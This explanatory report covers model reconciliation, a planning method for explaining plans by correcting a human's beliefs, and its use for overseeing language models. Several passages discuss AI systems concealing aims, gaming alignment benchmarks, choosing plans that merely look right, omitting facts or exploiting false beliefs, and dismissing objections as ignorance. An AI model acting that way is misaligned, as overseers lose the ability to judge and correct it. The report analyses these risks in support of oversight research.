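# Model reconciliation as a method for overseeing language models more capable than their overseers

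## What is model reconciliation, and what has it to do with overseeing language models?

Model reconciliation is a method for an AI system to explain a plan to a person. It comes from automated planning, the branch of AI that studies how programs choose sequences of actions to reach a goal. The system compares the task description it plans from with what the person believes that description to be, then tells the person about the differences that make the plan look wrong. Researchers developed the method for robots and decision-support software. People now face a similar situation with language models, the neural networks behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, because they have to judge work that relies on facts they may not have.

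Suppose an engineer asks an AI agent to update an old software library on her company's payment server. She expects it to install version 5, the newest release, but it proposes version 4. Version 5 does not run on the server's ageing operating system, and installing it would stop payments. The engineer doesn't know this, so she thinks the agent has made a mistake and is about to reject its proposal.

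The same proposal would be bad if the company had replaced that operating system last month and the agent were working from an outdated inventory file. Version 5 would then run, and version 4 has a known security hole. The engineer can't tell the two situations apart by looking at the plan or by asking for a reason, since the agent will say both times that version 5 does not run on this server. Good oversight means that she accepts version 4 when the operating system is old and rejects it when the operating system is new. An explanation that simply makes her comfortable with version 4 would lead her to accept it in both cases.

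### Task models and plans

Planning researchers make such cases precise by writing the task down. A task model is a formal description of a task, and in the notation of Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, it is a tuple:

$$M = \langle \langle F, A \rangle, I, G \rangle$$

$F$ is a finite set of facts that can be true or false, for instance "the robot is at location 1". A state of the world is the set of facts that hold at a given moment. $I$ is the starting state, and $G$ is the goal, the set of facts the agent has to bring about. $A$ is the set of available actions. Each action $a$ has a cost $c_a$, a set of preconditions $pre(a)$, a set of facts $eff^+(a)$ that it makes true and a set $eff^-(a)$ that it makes false. The agent can take an action only in a state where all its preconditions hold. The next state is the old one with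 $eff^+(a)$ added and $eff^-(a)$ removed.

A plan $\pi$ is a sequence of actions that leads from $I$ to a state where everything in $G$ is true. Its cost, $C(\pi, M)$, is the sum of the costs of its actions. A sequence has infinite cost if one of its actions cannot be carried out or if it does not reach the goal. An optimal plan has the lowest possible cost, written $C^*_M$. Cost depends on the task model $M$, so the same sequence of actions can be optimal under one model and wasteful or impossible under another.

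That is why the method needs two task models. $M^R$ is the agent's task model, the one from which it plans (the R stands for robot). $M^H$ is the human's task model: what the human believes the agent's task model to be. A plan calls for explanation when it is optimal in $M^R$ but, in $M^H$, costs more than the best plan the human can see:

$$C(\pi, M^R) = C^*_{M^R} \quad \text{but} \quad C(\pi, M^H) > C^*_{M^H}$$

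Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate this with Fetch, a mobile robot that may topple over if it drives without first tucking in its arm and lowering its torso. Its job is to carry a block from one place to another. The robot's plan is to pick up the block, tuck, move and put the block down. A person who knows nothing about the robot's balance expects the same plan without the tuck, which they see as a wasted step. The table sets out the example, assuming every action has a cost of 1.

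| | Agent's task model ($M^R$) | Human's task model ($M^H$) | $M^H$ after the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What moving requires | arm tucked, torso lowered | neither | arm tucked |
| What tucking achieves | arm tucked, torso lowered | arm tucked | arm tucked |
| Cost of the cheapest plan | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Cost of the robot's plan | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The explanation is one statement, that moving has the precondition "arm tucked". Once the person adds it to her picture, that picture allows no better plan than the robot's. She still doesn't know that the torso matters, but she can accept this plan without knowing it. Finding the smallest sufficient set of corrections is a separate search problem for the agent.

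In planning, a "model" is a description of a task that a person could read, whereas in machine learning it is a trained network. This report calls the first a "task model" and uses "language model" only for a network. A language model doesn't come with a readable task model, because whatever description of the task guides its output is implicit in billions of numerical weights.

The symbol $M^H$ can also mislead, because its meaning varies between sources. In the 2017 paper and in the definitions above, it stands for the human's beliefs about the agent. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024), a book from the same research group, uses $M^R_h$ for those beliefs and $M^H$ for the human's own goals and abilities. The person watching Fetch knows that she herself can cross a room with her arms out, but the plan puzzles her because of what she believes the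 robot can do.

### Conforming or explaining

An agent that can predict the human's surprise has two ways of dealing with it.

The agent can choose an explicable plan, meaning one that comes close to what the human expects, even if it has a higher cost in $M^R$. Formally, the plan must reach the goal in $M^R$, and its cost in $M^H$ must be close to that of the best plan there. On the payment server, the agent might install version 5 together with a compatibility layer. The server would run more slowly, but the engineer would see the version number she expected and ask no questions. Fetch doesn't have this option, because every plan that works in $M^R$ includes the tuck, which will look odd to someone who thinks tucking is pointless.

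The alternative, model reconciliation, is to keep the plan and change $M^H$. Chakraborti and colleagues introduced it in 2017. They objected that planners in earlier research justified their decisions in terms of their own task models, and that researchers assumed this would help the listener. They called this kind of explanation a "soliloquy". It works for an expert debugger who already knows the system, but for everyone else it can be true without addressing what confused them. Someone who asks why Fetch tucked its arm learns little from a proof that the four-step plan reaches the goal, because she never doubted that. She wants to know why the robot didn't follow the three-step plan.

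The three-step plan is the foil, the alternative the human had expected. In *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020) treat a request for explanation as the question "why this plan and not that one?", though the questioner may not state the alternative. A good answer lets the questioner check for herself that the foil fails or is no better than the plan. Whether an answer is good therefore depends on the listener. Sreedharan and colleagues give the analogy of a doctor who explains a diagnosis differently to a patient than to a colleague.

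They also point out that people ask for explanations when behaviour conflicts with their picture of whoever is behaving, whether or not the behaviour is a mistake. A toddler who makes the best possible chess move is baffling too. So an overseer who treats her surprise as evidence of a mistake will sometimes be right, but she will do worst where the system has information she lacks.

Under the 2017 definition, each correction in an explanation adds or removes a single element of $M^H$, such as one precondition or one fact about the starting state, and must agree with $M^R$. An agent that follows this rule can't invent a convenient precondition. But the rule doesn't require $M^R$, the agent's own task model, to be accurate. In the case of the outdated inventory file, "version 5 does not run on this server" is false, but it is still a valid explanation because it moves $M^H$ towards $M^R$ and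 makes version 4 look like the best choice.

The explanation is still useful to the engineer because it gives her a specific claim to check. Before, she had a plan she disliked and no particular place to look. Now she can look up the server's operating system in a minute. Chakraborti and colleagues mention, without developing the point, that the human can either accept the explanation or negotiate in further dialogue, for instance to get the robot's own task model changed. Negotiation is a side issue if the goal is a robot teammate that people understand, but it may be the more valuable part of the exchange if the goal is to catch a system's errors.

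### The oversight problem

Oversight here means people judging, correcting or rejecting what an AI system does. Developers of language models depend on it both during training and afterwards. In a common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a separate scoring network learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. After training, people test the language model, read samples of its work and decide whether to release it or act on its advice.

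All of this assumes that the people can tell good work from bad. Suppose the engineer's rejection of version 4 ends up in a training set. If the operating system really is old, she has lost a good plan, and training on her rejection also pushes the language model slightly towards plans that look right to people who don't know the system is old.

The assumption is harder to defend for larger tasks. In a June progress report, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, described a benchmark called MirrorCode, in which AI agents have to recreate complex programs in a different programming language without access to the source code. Current agents complete such tasks even when the work would take a human weeks. A reviewer can at least run the original and recreated programs and compare their outputs. There is usually no similar check for a research plan or a judgment about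 whether a safety test was sound, so the reviewer's verdict is limited by how well they understand the work.

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gives one indication of how well the checks work at present in the misalignment section of its *Risk Report* (August 2026). Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic argues that severe misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown to the company is very unlikely. It also lists ways it could be wrong. For example, its language models may have stronger hidden capabilities than it believes, and may recognise more often than it believes that they are being tested.

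Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), assessed the argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe is indeed low, mainly because the language models' capabilities are still limited. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto it, though it made no redactions. Because the researchers' reassurance rests mainly on limited capabilities, it gets weaker with each more capable release.

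In an earlier, similar review in May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's case that its language models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion because of evidence from outside Anthropic's report, including METR's own tests, but found the evidence in the report inadequate to establish it. The report's staff survey was too small and too coarse to support much of a conclusion, and Anthropic's summary had counted one missing response as a "no". Cotra (2026) describes the general difficulty in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*: there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught language models to game the alignment benchmarks that companies report.

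Model reconciliation would not fix most of this. The method assumes that the agent truthfully discloses the relevant parts of its task model, and a system that conceals its aims has strong reason to conceal those parts too. The method addresses a narrower failure, in which the system is honest and the overseer is competent, but she gets the answer wrong because she lacks a fact.

### Two uses for an overseer

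The most obvious use of model reconciliation is to inform the overseer before she judges a plan. The system estimates what she believes and corrects the beliefs that would lead her to misjudge the plan. The engineer learns about the operating system and then decides. Some people object that if AI systems become more intelligent than any human, making them explain their correct decisions only holds them back. Sreedharan and colleagues reply that people need to be able to contest important decisions, and that systems trained on raw data fail in unanticipated ways, which explanations can help expose. That seems right as far as it goes, but explanations then have to meet a demanding standard, making the engineer better at rejecting bad plans as well as readier to accept good ones. Her satisfaction is weak evidence that they meet it because, as the same book warns, people can be satisfied with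 misleading explanations that match what they want to hear. A system could also use the same methods to exploit her false beliefs instead of correcting them.

The method is also harder to use this way when the system is more capable than its overseer. The 2017 method assumes that the human can plan as well as the agent, so she will see that the plan is best once she has the right facts. Chakraborti and colleagues' 2020 survey lists limited reasoning power as a reason people need explanations, separate from mistaken beliefs about the task. One sentence about an operating system is enough to settle the question of version 4, but it will take more than that to show an overseer that a plan with thousands of interacting steps is best, even if all her beliefs about the task are correct.

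A less obvious use is interpreting what a misinformed overseer tells the system. Suppose the engineer rejects version 4 and adds, "Always install the newest release." Following that instruction literally would break the payment server. A system with a decent estimate of $M^H$ could work out that she said it because she believes version 5 runs there, and that she wants the newest release that works. It could then ask her, or tell her the fact she is missing, before treating the rejection as evidence of her preferences. In training, the same idea would mean interpreting a rater's verdict based on what the rater knew at the time.

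The outdated inventory file shows the danger. The engineer is right and the agent is wrong, but the agent again assumes that she doesn't know about the operating system. A system that attributes objections to ignorance can dismiss any objection this way, including the ones that ought to stop it. Some objections also don't come from mistaken beliefs. The engineer may know all about the operating system and still prefer an hour of lost payments to a security hole. She and the agent would then disagree about what matters, and no fact about the server would resolve the disagreement.

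## How does an agent find the smallest explanation that makes its plan acceptable?

To correct someone's picture of a task, an agent first needs a list of the things it could correct. Chakraborti and colleagues produce one by breaking each task model into separate statements. Every fact in the starting state becomes a statement, and so does every fact in the goal, every precondition and effect of every action, and every action's cost. "Moving has the precondition arm tucked" is a statement in Fetch's task model that is missing from the human's. If $\Gamma(M)$ stands for the set of statements that describe a task model $M$, the differences between agent and human are the statements that appear in one set but not in the other:

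$$D = \Gamma(M^R)\,\triangle\,\Gamma(M^H)$$

An explanation $E$ is a subset of $D$. When the human hears it, she adds to her model the statements in $E$ that belong to $M^R$ and removes the ones that don't. The result, $M^H + E$, lies between her original model and the agent's. With $n$ differences there are $2^n$ possible explanations, including the empty one and all of $D$.

The input to the model reconciliation problem is $M^R$, $M^H$ and a plan $\pi^*$ that is optimal in $M^R$. In the 2017 definition, an explanation only has to narrow the gap between what the plan costs in the human's eyes and the best she thinks possible. Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2021), in *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, ask for more. The gap has to close, so that the plan is optimal in the corrected picture:

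$$C(\pi^*, M^H + E) = C^*_{M^H + E}$$

An explanation that meets this condition is complete. It addresses every possible foil at once, so it is the safe choice when the person asks "why this plan?" without saying what she expected. If she names her foil, the agent only has to show that this one alternative fails or costs more.

When the plan is better than anything the human thought possible, she doubts that it works at all. Showing her that it does may not be enough, because the correction that makes the plan workable can also lead her to see a shortcut that doesn't exist. Suppose a robot tells her that a corridor she thought was closed is open. If she also wrongly believes that a door halfway down the corridor leads straight to the goal, she will now ask why the robot didn't use the door.

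$D$ contains only disagreements, so an explanation can reveal an agent's mistake only where the overseer believes something else. If the engineer at the payment company had relied on the same outdated inventory file as the agent, both would believe that the server runs the old operating system. That belief would not be in $D$, so no explanation would include it.

### What an explanation should achieve

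Completeness is one of four requirements that Chakraborti and colleagues set. An explanation should also be concise, because a longer one takes more effort to absorb. They measure length by the number of changes to $M^H$, which is a rough proxy, since some statements are much harder to grasp than others. The explanation should also be monotonic, meaning that the plan should still look optimal to the person if she later learns about any of the remaining differences. Finally, the agent should be able to compute the explanation in reasonable time. These requirements conflict, and each kind of explanation balances them differently.

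The agent's simplest option is to list all of $D$. This explanation is always complete and monotonic, because it turns $M^H$ into $M^R$, but it can be arbitrarily long. The agent can shorten it by mentioning only the differences that concern actions in its plan. The shorter version can still include many differences the person doesn't need to know, and it can omit the one that makes her question the plan. Suppose the engineer believes her company has a tool that upgrades the library in a single step, but the company has retired it. The agent's plan doesn't use the tool, so the explanation would not mention that it was retired, and she would still wonder why the agent didn't use it.

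A minimally complete explanation (MCE) is the shortest selection that is complete:

$$E^{MCE} = \arg\min_{E \subseteq D} |E| \quad \text{such that} \quad C(\pi^*, M^H + E) = C^*_{M^H + E}$$

A minimally monotonic explanation (MME) is the shortest selection that is complete and remains so under every possible addition:

$$E^{MME} = \arg\min_{E \subseteq D} |E| \quad \text{such that} \quad C(\pi^*, M^H + E') = C^*_{M^H + E'} \;\text{ for all } E' \text{ with } E \subseteq E' \subseteq D$$

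An MME is always complete, so it can never be shorter than an MCE.

| Kind of explanation | Complete | Concise | Monotonic | Easy to compute | Length in the Fetch example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All differences | yes | no | yes | yes | 3 |
| Differences in the plan's actions | not always | sometimes | not always | yes | 3 |
| MCE | yes | yes | not always | no | 1 |
| MME | yes | yes | yes | no | 2 |

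### The Fetch robot in full

Fetch's task model contains three statements that the person's model lacks: moving requires a tucked arm, moving requires a lowered torso, and tucking the arm also lowers the torso. Both models include a crouching action, which lowers the torso without affecting the arm.

Three differences give eight possible selections, few enough to work through by hand.

| What the person has heard | Cheapest plan she can see | Robot's plan in her eyes | Complete? |
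|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 3 steps | 4 steps | no |
| moving requires a tucked arm | 4 steps | 4 steps | yes |
| moving requires a lowered torso | 4 steps | fails | no |
| tucking lowers the torso | 3 steps | 4 steps | no |
| moving requires a tucked arm and a lowered torso | 5 steps | fails | no |
| moving requires a tucked arm; tucking lowers the torso | 4 steps | 4 steps | yes |
| moving requires a lowered torso; tucking lowers the torso | 4 steps | 4 steps | yes |
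| all three | 4 steps | 4 steps | yes |

The MCE is the single statement that moving requires a tucked arm. Suppose the person accepts it and later reads in the manual that moving also requires a lowered torso. She still thinks that tucking does nothing to the torso, so she believes the robot must tuck, then crouch, then move, which makes the plan five steps long. The robot's four-step plan no longer makes sense to her and looks as if it would fail, even though what she learned about the robot is true.

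Chakraborti and colleagues give an MME that avoids this by explaining that moving requires a lowered torso and that tucking the arm lowers it. The only remaining difference concerns the tucked arm, and learning about it would not invalidate the explanation. This MME does not contain the MCE, so an agent that has given the shorter MCE can't assume that it has already given part of the longer MME.

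However, the table also shows a second MME, made up of the statements that moving requires a tucked arm and that tucking lowers the torso. It is as short and durable as the first, and it does include the MCE. Sreedharan and colleagues prove that there can be more than one MCE or MME, and they cite earlier work in which people preferred explanations about the effects of actions to formally equivalent ones.

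The two MMEs are far from equivalent for an overseer. A person who has heard only the first doesn't know that moving requires a tucked arm. She thinks Fetch could also crouch and drive off with its arm stretched out, which takes four steps too. The definition allows this because it only rules out better plans, and this one is just as short as the robot's. She is right to accept the robot's plan, but she would also accept the crouching plan if another robot proposed it, and that robot might topple over. After the second MME, she would know about the arm and reject the crouching plan. The number of statements in an explanation doesn't show whether it leaves her with a dangerous belief.

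Sreedharan and colleagues' search-and-rescue example has a similar gap. A robot inside a damaged building and a commander outside start with the same blueprint, but the collapse has opened some passages and blocked others. The robot takes a route that the commander believes is closed. Its minimally complete explanation (MCE) is that the passage is now clear. The explanation omits the rubble blocking the route she had expected, because the robot's plan looks best to her without that fact. She will judge this plan correctly but may still send the next robot into the rubble. An MCE gives a person enough information to judge one plan, but an agent that wanted to deceive her could also exploit the freedom to omit facts.

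### Searching upwards for an MCE

The search for an MCE starts from $M^H$ and adds corrections until the plan is acceptable. It uses A*, a standard search algorithm, which here keeps a queue of candidate explanations and always tests the one with the fewest corrections first, starting with the empty explanation. For each candidate, it applies the corrections to $M^H$ and runs a planner on the result to find the cost of the best plan there. If $\pi^*$ has the same cost, the search stops and returns the candidate. Otherwise it makes new candidates by adding each remaining correction in turn, and queues those it has not already seen. Because it tests shorter explanations before longer ones, the first that succeeds is an MCE. For Fetch it needs at most four tests, one for the empty explanation and one for each single statement.

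The tests make this slow because each one requires solving a whole planning problem to optimality. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore search first among corrections to actions that occur either in the robot's plan or in the best plan the human can currently see. If an explanation is one action correction short of complete, some rival plan still appears to have a lower cost than the robot's. Correcting an action that neither plan uses would leave both costs unchanged, so the missing correction must concern an action in one of the two plans.

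The search gives all corrections equal weight, but an engineer can assign different weights without changing the algorithm. This may be more useful for oversight, because the definition of an MCE does not favour explanations that the overseer can check over other complete explanations. If statements she can look up in a minute have lower weights than statements she has to take on trust, the search will favour an explanation she can test.

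### Searching downwards for an MME

Searching for an MME from $M^H$ is awkward because confirming a candidate means testing everything the person might learn afterwards. Chakraborti and colleagues instead start from $M^R$, where the plan is optimal by assumption, and look for the largest set of differences $W \subseteq D$ that the explanation can omit. The plan must stay optimal when the person is ignorant of all of $W$ or of any part of it. The explanation has to include everything outside $W$, so the MME is $D \setminus W$.

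In the Fetch example, the search first withholds one statement at a time. The plan still looks optimal if the person doesn't know that moving requires a tucked arm, or if she doesn't know that moving requires a lowered torso. If she doesn't know that tucking lowers the torso, the plan looks invalid, so the explanation must include that statement, and the search can discard every larger set that withholds it. The only pair left to try is the two requirements for moving. If both are withheld, she expects the three-step plan again, so the robot can leave out either requirement but not both, which gives the two MMEs in the table.

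If withholding some set of differences makes the plan look wrong, the search can discard every larger set that includes it, because every subset of $W$ must also be safe to withhold. With this rule, the search expanded only 128, 64, 32 and 32 of the $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible task models in four BlocksWorld problems with 10 differences each. It still can't stop at its first success, as the MCE search does, because a larger set might also be safe to withhold.

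### How long the searches take

Chakraborti and colleagues tested both searches on three standard planning domains: BlocksWorld (stacking blocks), Logistics (delivering packages), and Rover (a planetary rover gathering data). They made each $M^H$ by randomly deleting preconditions and effects from a copy of $M^R$. The table gives the range over four problems in each domain.

| | BlocksWorld | Rover | Logistics |
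|---|---|---|---|
| All differences | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Differences in the plan's actions | 4–8 | 9–10 | 5 |
| Length of MCE | 2–3 | 1–2 | 4–5 |
| Length of MME | 3–5 | 1–2 | 4–5 |
| Time to find MCE | 12–127 seconds | 13–105 seconds | 71–100 seconds |
| Time to find MME | 5–18 minutes | 34–63 minutes | 9–14 seconds |

In BlocksWorld and Rover the agent could omit most of the differences from its explanation, while in Logistics it had to include nearly all of them. The MME search was so quick in Logistics because omitting almost any single difference made the plan unacceptable, which left little to explore. Restricting the explanation to the plan's own actions saved little in Rover and nothing in Logistics.

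The MME was the same length as the MCE in all eight Rover and Logistics problems. In such cases, an agent can give the durable explanation without adding statements, and the only drawback is the extra computing time. The durable explanation needed extra statements only in BlocksWorld.

Search times grew steeply with the number of differences between the two models. In a separate set of BlocksWorld problems, finding an MCE took between 2 and 19 seconds with 3 differences. With 10 differences, it took 48 seconds on the easiest problem and about 6,800 seconds, almost two hours, on each of the two hardest. Hardware and planners have improved since 2017, but 10 is a very small number of differences between an expert system's model and a layperson's.

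To save time, the researchers also tried replacing the optimality test with three faster checks. First, the robot's plan must work in the corrected model. Second, either the robot's plan must cost less there than in $M^H$, or the plan that the human originally expected must now fail. Third, every action in the robot's plan must make true some fact that stays true until a later action or the goal needs it. An optimal plan always passes the third check, because otherwise removing the unneeded action would lower the plan's cost.

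These checks don't guarantee a complete explanation. In two of the Logistics problems, the approximate search returned 3 statements when a complete explanation needed at least 5. It finished in 36 seconds instead of about 100, but the person would know that the robot's plan works and could still think of one that seemed better. In BlocksWorld and Rover, the approximate search found explanations of the right length but saved hardly any time.

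Testing with random deletions is also lenient in one respect. Someone whose $M^H$ comes from deleting statements lacks some facts, but she never believes in an effect that doesn't exist. Real people make both kinds of error.

### Why no shortcut is likely

Five years passed before Sreedharan, Bercher and Kambhampati (2022) established how hard the problem is in general. In *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations*, they proved that deciding whether a complete explanation with exactly $k$ changes exists is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete for tasks in which every action costs 1.

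The better-known class NP contains questions where a "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. A completed sudoku grid is such a proof. $\Sigma_2^P$ is one level up. It contains questions of the form "is there a choice $u$ such that, for every reply $v$, a quick check succeeds?":

$$\exists u \;\forall v:\; \text{check}(x, u, v) = 1$$

Here $x$ is the reconciliation problem, $u$ is an explanation, and $v$ ranges over all action sequences shorter than the robot's plan. The explanation is good if none of these sequences reaches the goal. "Complete" means that the question belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other question in it. If an algorithm could always answer it quickly, P would equal NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

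The first half of the proof shows that the question belongs to $\Sigma_2^P$ by translating it into a logical formula. One group of variables represents the choice of $k$ corrections, a second represents the robot's plan, and a third represents any plan at least one step shorter. The formula is true if some setting of the first two groups makes the robot's plan work while no setting of the third gives a plan that reaches the goal.

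For the other half, they take an arbitrary formula of the form "there is an $X$ such that for all $Y$, $\varphi$ holds" and turn it into a reconciliation problem. The corrections in an explanation set the relevant facts of the starting state, so choosing an explanation amounts to choosing $X$. Any plan shorter than the robot's amounts to a choice of $Y$ that makes $\varphi$ false. An explanation of the right size therefore exists exactly when the formula is true, so a fast way to solve reconciliation problems would also be a fast way to decide all such formulas.

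Finding a complete explanation is hard only when it must be short. The agent can always list all of $D$, which takes time proportional to the length of the list. Finding a short explanation is also harder than finding a plan of comparable length, which is an NP-complete problem (again assuming that certain complexity classes are distinct, as researchers believe). These results apply to the worst case, and many practical problems are much easier.

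The "for every" part affects the person as well as the agent. A one-sentence explanation may be complete only because thousands of alternatives all fail, and she can confirm that for herself only by ruling them out. The proof, like the 2017 paper, measures an explanation by its length, which doesn't account for the work of checking those alternatives.

### Reconciliation as a problem in logic

*On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation* (Vasileiou, Previti and Yeoh, 2020) generalizes the problem from plans to any two collections of logical statements. The agent's collection $KB_a$ implies a conclusion $\varphi$ that the human's collection $KB_h$ does not. The task is to find the smallest set of statements from $KB_a$ that, when added to $KB_h$, makes $\varphi$ follow. In the planning case, $\varphi$ is the statement that no sequence of fewer than $n$ steps reaches the goal, where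 $n$ is the length of the agent's plan.

Their algorithm is easiest to follow in an example. They give one in abstract letters, which fits a variant of the payment-server case. The agent wants the engineer to see that version 4 has to go on the server, and it knows five things:

1. Either version 4 or version 5 has to go on the server.
2. Version 5 needs a new operating system.
3. The server does not have a new operating system.
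4. Version 5 needs 16 gigabytes of memory.
5. The server does not have 16 gigabytes of memory.

The engineer already knows statement 3. The agent has two independent arguments against version 5, one about the operating system and one about memory.

The algorithm first tests whether the conclusion follows from what she already knows. It doesn't, so the algorithm looks for a correction set, a minimal group of statements such that she could still deny the conclusion without contradiction if the agent told her everything except those statements. Statements 2 and 4 form one. If she has heard neither, she can believe that version 5 would run without problems, so any successful explanation must include at least one of them.

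The algorithm tries statement 2 alone. The conclusion still doesn't follow, because for all she knows the server needs neither version. This yields another correction set, containing only statement 1. The smallest selection that includes at least one member of each correction set is statements 1 and 2. Such a selection is called a hitting set, which explains the paper's title. With those two statements added to statement 3, the conclusion follows and the algorithm stops, having tested three of the sixteen possible selections. It chose this argument, part of which she already knew, because the argument about memory would have taken three statements.

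Vasileiou and colleagues compared their program with the 2017 search on twelve planning problems. When the human's task model lacked one precondition or one effect per action, the two were usually about equally fast. When it lacked several of both, the 2017 search exceeded the 25-minute limit on all twelve problems, while the new program solved every one in under two and a half minutes, and most in a few seconds. But on one BlocksWorld problem with smaller gaps in the human's model, the new program took 125 seconds and the 2017 search took 9.5.

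They also ran it on logic problems from a solver competition that were unrelated to planning. In one of these, the smallest explanation was 708 statements long, and the program found it in 92 seconds. Even the smallest explanation has to cover the gap between two sets of beliefs, so it may still be far longer than anyone would read.

Sreedharan and colleagues point out in their complexity paper that the 2017 search and the logical version are not quite equivalent. The logical version explains by adding statements, and it removes a human's false belief only if that belief contradicts something in $KB_a$. A human can believe that an action has an effect it doesn't have without contradicting anything in $KB_a$. This mistake can make an impossible shortcut look possible, and adding true statements won't correct it. The program also deals with whether the plan works before it deals with whether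 the plan is optimal. The smallest explanation for the first can increase the amount of explanation needed for the second, so the combined explanation may be longer than necessary.

The move to logic has let researchers apply reconciliation more widely. Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues (2022), in *A Logic-Based Explanation Generation Framework for Classical and Hybrid Planning Problems*, extend it to tasks where actions take time and quantities such as fuel change continuously. Sarwar (2025), in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, handles tasks of that kind that have no solution. The agent explains why it has no plan by finding a smallest group of constraints that can't all hold together.

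Vasileiou and colleagues treat each belief as either held or not held, but people are often unsure. *Model Reconciliation via Cost-Optimal Explanations in Probabilistic Logic Programming* (Tang, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) attaches probabilities to the facts in both the agent's and the human's models. The two disagree when one finds a conclusion more probable than its negation and the other finds it less probable, judging each by the most probable scenario in which it holds. The method gives each change to the human's model a weight, which can differ for changing a probability, adding a fact, adding a rule or deleting one, and looks for the explanation with the lowest total weight. In the paper's example, the conclusion depends on a fact that the human thinks is 30% likely and the agent thinks is 70% likely, and the best explanation corrects only the human's probability for that fact.

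The faster search relies on a theorem that a conclusion is at least as probable as its negation exactly when at least one line of argument for it uses only premises that are each at least 50% likely. The search therefore has to repair only one line of argument to persuade a doubter, and it can ignore corrections to premises that are already above 50%.

### Newer methods for plans

The "exists, for every" structure in the complexity proof suggests a two-player game, and the newest method for ordinary planning problems uses it. *Compiling Model Reconciliation Explanation Problems into Stackelberg and FOND Planning Problems* (Sreedharan and Bercher, 2026) translates the search for an explanation into a Stackelberg planning problem, in which a leader acts first and a follower responds. The leader makes up to $k$ corrections to the human's task model and then carries out the robot's plan in the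 corrected version. The follower wins if the plan fails or if the follower can reach the goal in fewer steps. If the follower can't win, the leader's corrections are a complete explanation. Planners for such games already exist, so any improvement in them also speeds up the search for explanations.

The second translation uses FOND planning, which is planning for actions with unpredictable outcomes. A solution must succeed whatever those outcomes are, and they represent all the shorter sequences that the explanation has to rule out.

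The tests of both translations used 100 problems from four domains, with five altered facts in each starting state and a 30-minute limit. The Stackelberg version solved all 100 problems, the hitting-set program solved 70, and the FOND version solved 18. The old approach, a plain search through explanations in order of length, also solved all 100. On the largest problems, from an air-travel domain, the old approach took about 50 seconds and the Stackelberg version about 330. The Stackelberg version was faster in BlocksWorld, where the explanations were longest.

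Sreedharan and Bercher attribute the old search's good performance to short explanations, which averaged between 1 and 3.6 changes. That seems right, but the performance also depended on having only five differences to choose from. With 1,000 differences, there are about 167 million explanations of three changes or fewer, and a plain search might have to run a planner on a large share of them. Nobody has reported tests on anything like that scale.

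All of these programs also take $M^H$ as an input. The researchers made $M^H$ by altering a copy of $M^R$, so they knew exactly what the hypothetical human believed.

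## What if the agent does not know what the human believes, or the human cannot follow the reasoning?

Outside an experiment, nobody gives the agent a correct copy of $M^H$. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) lists three assumptions behind most work on reconciliation: the agent's task model is the truth, the agent has access to the human's task model, and neither model contains any uncertainty. The original method also assumes that the human plans as well as the agent. In *Human-Aware AI*, Sreedharan (2023) argues that gaps in knowledge, vocabulary and inferential ability cause the mismatch between what people expect of AI systems and what the systems do. The agent may not know what the human believes, or it may reason in terms she doesn't have. She may also know all the relevant facts and still not see what follows from them.

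### One explanation for two possible listeners

Suppose the Fetch robot has to explain its plan (pick up the block, tuck its arm, move, put the block down) without knowing how much of the manual the listener has read. A newcomer thinks that moving has no special requirements. Someone who has read one page knows that moving requires a lowered torso. She doesn't know that it also requires a tucked arm, or that tucking the arm lowers the torso, so she thinks the plan will fail because the robot doesn't crouch before moving.

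| What the robot explains | Newcomer | Reader of the manual |
|---|---|---|
| moving requires a tucked arm | accepts the plan | thinks the plan will fail |
| tucking lowers the torso | thinks tucking is a wasted step | accepts the plan |
| both | accepts the plan | accepts the plan |

*Handling Model Uncertainty and Multiplicity in Explanations via Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2018) introduced conformant explanations, which make the plan look best in every task model the agent thinks the listener might have. If two listeners would each need a different statement to be convinced, the agent has to give both.

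The pair of statements in the last row is also an MME for the newcomer. An MME still works whatever else she learns, so it also works for anyone who already knows some of those other things.

Checking every possible listener separately soon becomes impractical, because $k$ uncertain statements allow for $2^k$ task models. Sreedharan and colleagues check only two. In the easiest model, actions have none of the uncertain preconditions and all of the uncertain helpful effects. In the hardest, they have all of the uncertain preconditions and none of the uncertain helpful effects. Any plan that works in a harder model also works in an easier one. So if the agent's plan works in the hardest model, it works in all of them, and if no plan beats it in the easiest model, no plan beats it in any of the others. The agent therefore has to solve the easiest model to optimality and check that its own plan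 works in the hardest. In the Fetch example, the newcomer has the easiest model and the reader of the manual has the hardest.

The agent can also give each possible task model $M^H_i$ a probability. The robustness of an explanation is then the total probability of the task models in which it works:

$$R(E) = \sum_{i\,:\;\pi^* \text{ is optimal in } M^H_i + E} P(M^H_i)$$

A conformant explanation has a robustness of 1. If Fetch estimates that 80% of listeners are newcomers, the single statement about the tucked arm has a robustness of 0.8. That statement is half as long as the conformant explanation, but it doesn't work for listeners who have read the manual. This matters for oversight because overseers with unusual knowledge are the most likely to catch a mistake.

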